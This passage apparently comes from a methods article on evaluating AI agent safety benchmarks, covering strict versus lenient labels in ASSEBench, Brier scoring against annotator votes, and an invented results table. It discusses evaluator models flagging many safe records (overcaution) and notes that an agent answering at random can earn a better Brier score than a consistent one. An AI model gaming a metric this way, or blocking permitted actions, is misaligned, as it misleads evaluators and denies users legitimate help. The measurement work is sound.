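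Tang and colleagues also show a good way to report exclusions. Their main results omit 16 moments that their software could not score. They repeated the analysis with all 700 moments, and again with another 32 doubtful moments removed. The models' ranking by share of safe actions stayed the same each time, and no model's share changed by more than 3.1 points.

### Strict and lenient labels

An evaluator can also keep the contested cases and label them twice. For ASSEBench, Luo and colleagues had experts relabel the ambiguous records under two standards. Under the strict standard, a record is unsafe if the agent's behaviour could cause harm on any plausible reading. Under the lenient one, a record is safe unless it contains clear and direct evidence of significant harm. All other records keep their original labels.

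In one example, a user asks how to get around a filter that blocks links to pirated films. The agent refuses to provide links but explains in general terms what VPNs and the Tor browser do. The strict label is "unsafe", because the explanation could help the user reach the films. The lenient label is "safe", because the agent refused the harmful part and described tools with legitimate uses.

Of 1,476 records, 835 are unsafe under the strict standard and 575 under the lenient one, so the labels of at least 260 records (18%) depend on the standard. Switching standards also reverses the order of two models used as evaluators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models are now old, so the result is useful mainly as evidence about the design. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision and recall.

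| | Strict labels | Lenient labels |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5: accuracy | 83.5% | 74.1% |
| Gemini 2.0: accuracy | 68.0% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5: unsafe records missed | 0% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.0: unsafe records missed | 52.1% | 44.7% |
| Claude 3.5: safe records flagged | about 38% | about 42% |
| Gemini 2.0: safe records flagged | about 6% | 0% |

Under both standards, Claude 3.5 misses almost no unsafe records but raises many false alarms, while Gemini 2.0 misses about half of the unsafe records and raises few false alarms. Which model is more accurate still depends on the standard, largely because the lenient standard has fewer unsafe records to miss and more safe ones to flag. If only this mix had changed and both models had kept their error rates from the strict standard, their accuracies would have been almost equal, at about 77% and 76%.

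Some of the difference between the strict and lenient results may come from changed answers instead of changed labels, because Luo and colleagues seem to have run the models twice. The published figures imply that Claude 3.5 flagged roughly 120 fewer records in the lenient test, even though both tests used the same records apart from up to 72 that each set aside as examples. Collecting one set of decisions and scoring it against both sets of labels would avoid this problem.

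For an agent benchmark, the strict standard labels contested cases "hold" and the lenient one labels them "proceed". Reporting results under both shows how the missed-harm and false-alarm rates depend on the standard. However, each standard applies one tolerance for risk to every contested case, and someone might reasonably be strict about payments and relaxed about calendars.

### Scoring against vote shares

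On contested cases, an evaluator can compare the agent with all the annotators' votes instead of a single label. The simplest way is to compare how often the agent held with how often the annotators said it should. On DelegationBench's 53 split scenarios, the student annotators cast 81 of their 159 votes (51%) for holding. An agent that held on 20% of these scenarios would clearly be bolder than the students.

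Equal shares do not show that the agent holds on the same cases as people do. Suppose 80% of annotators would hold on one case and 40% on another. An agent that holds in 40% of trials on the first and 80% on the second has the same average as the annotators, 60%, but has the two cases the wrong way round. The Brier score detects this. For hold or proceed, it is:

Brier score = average over cases of (agent's hold share − annotators' hold share)²

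Lower scores are better. The agent in the example scores 0.4², or 0.16, on both cases, while an agent that matched the annotators would score 0. Pochampally uses a version that covers all four responses.

With few annotators, even a perfect match scores above 0, because the observed vote is only a sample. For a case that divides people 70 to 30, this sampling error adds an average of 0.7 × 0.3 / 3, or 0.07, to the score with three annotators, and 0.021 with ten. It adds the same amount for every agent, so it does not systematically favour any of them, but it makes scores hard to compare between benchmarks with different panel sizes.

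A more serious objection is that an inconsistent agent can get a better Brier score than a consistent one. If 70% of people would hold, an agent that always holds scores 0.09, while one that holds at random in 70% of trials gets a perfect 0. Few users would prefer the second agent, since it might ask before a purchase one day and make the same purchase without asking the next.

This may partly explain why, in Pochampally's results, the Brier scores of all ten models improved when the order of the four options was varied so that none always came first. Some of the improvement probably reflects a real reduction in bias towards certain positions. But changing the order can also make an undecided model vary its answers, which also improves the score. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the Brier score improved by only 0.002, while agreement with the majority fell by 2.7 points.

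### A filled-in table

The table below shows results for an invented agent on an invented benchmark. The writers produced 203 cases and removed three because the user's request was unclear. Ten annotators labelled the other 200 without seeing the agent's decisions. A case was clear-cut if at most one annotator dissented and contested otherwise, and this rule was fixed before scoring.

| Group | Measure | Count | Result | 95% interval, cases only |
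|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-cut, hold | Missed-harm rate | 4 of 70 | 5.7% | 2% to 14% |
| Clear-cut, proceed | False-alarm rate | 12 of 80 | 15.0% | 9% to 24% |
| Contested | Agent's hold share | 20 of 50 cases | 40% | 28% to 54% |
| Contested | Annotators' hold share | 310 of 500 votes | 62% | – |
| Contested | Brier score | 50 cases | 0.25 | – |
| Removed as faulty | – | 3 of 203 | – | – |

On the contested cases, the agent's hold rate is 22 percentage points below the annotators' 62%. This gap is not an error rate, and an agent with good judgment need not match the annotators' rate. Suppose seven of the ten annotators said "hold" on 40 of the contested cases and three did on the other 10, which gives the 310 "hold" votes. An agent that always sided with the majority would hold on 40 of the 50 cases, or 80%, and have a Brier score of 0.09. The evaluated agent leans towards proceeding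 compared with both the annotators and this majority-following agent.

Readers can also use the counts to apply their own standard. Someone who thinks an agent should hold whenever people are divided can add the 50 contested cases to the hold group. The agent proceeded on 30 of them, so its missed-harm rate becomes 34 of 120, or 28.3%, and its false-alarm rate stays at 15.0%. Someone who thinks the agent should proceed in such cases can add them to the proceed group instead, which makes the missed-harm rate 5.7% and the false-alarm rate 32 of 130, or 24.6%. A bank and a user who wants a quick calendar assistant could reasonably choose different standards.
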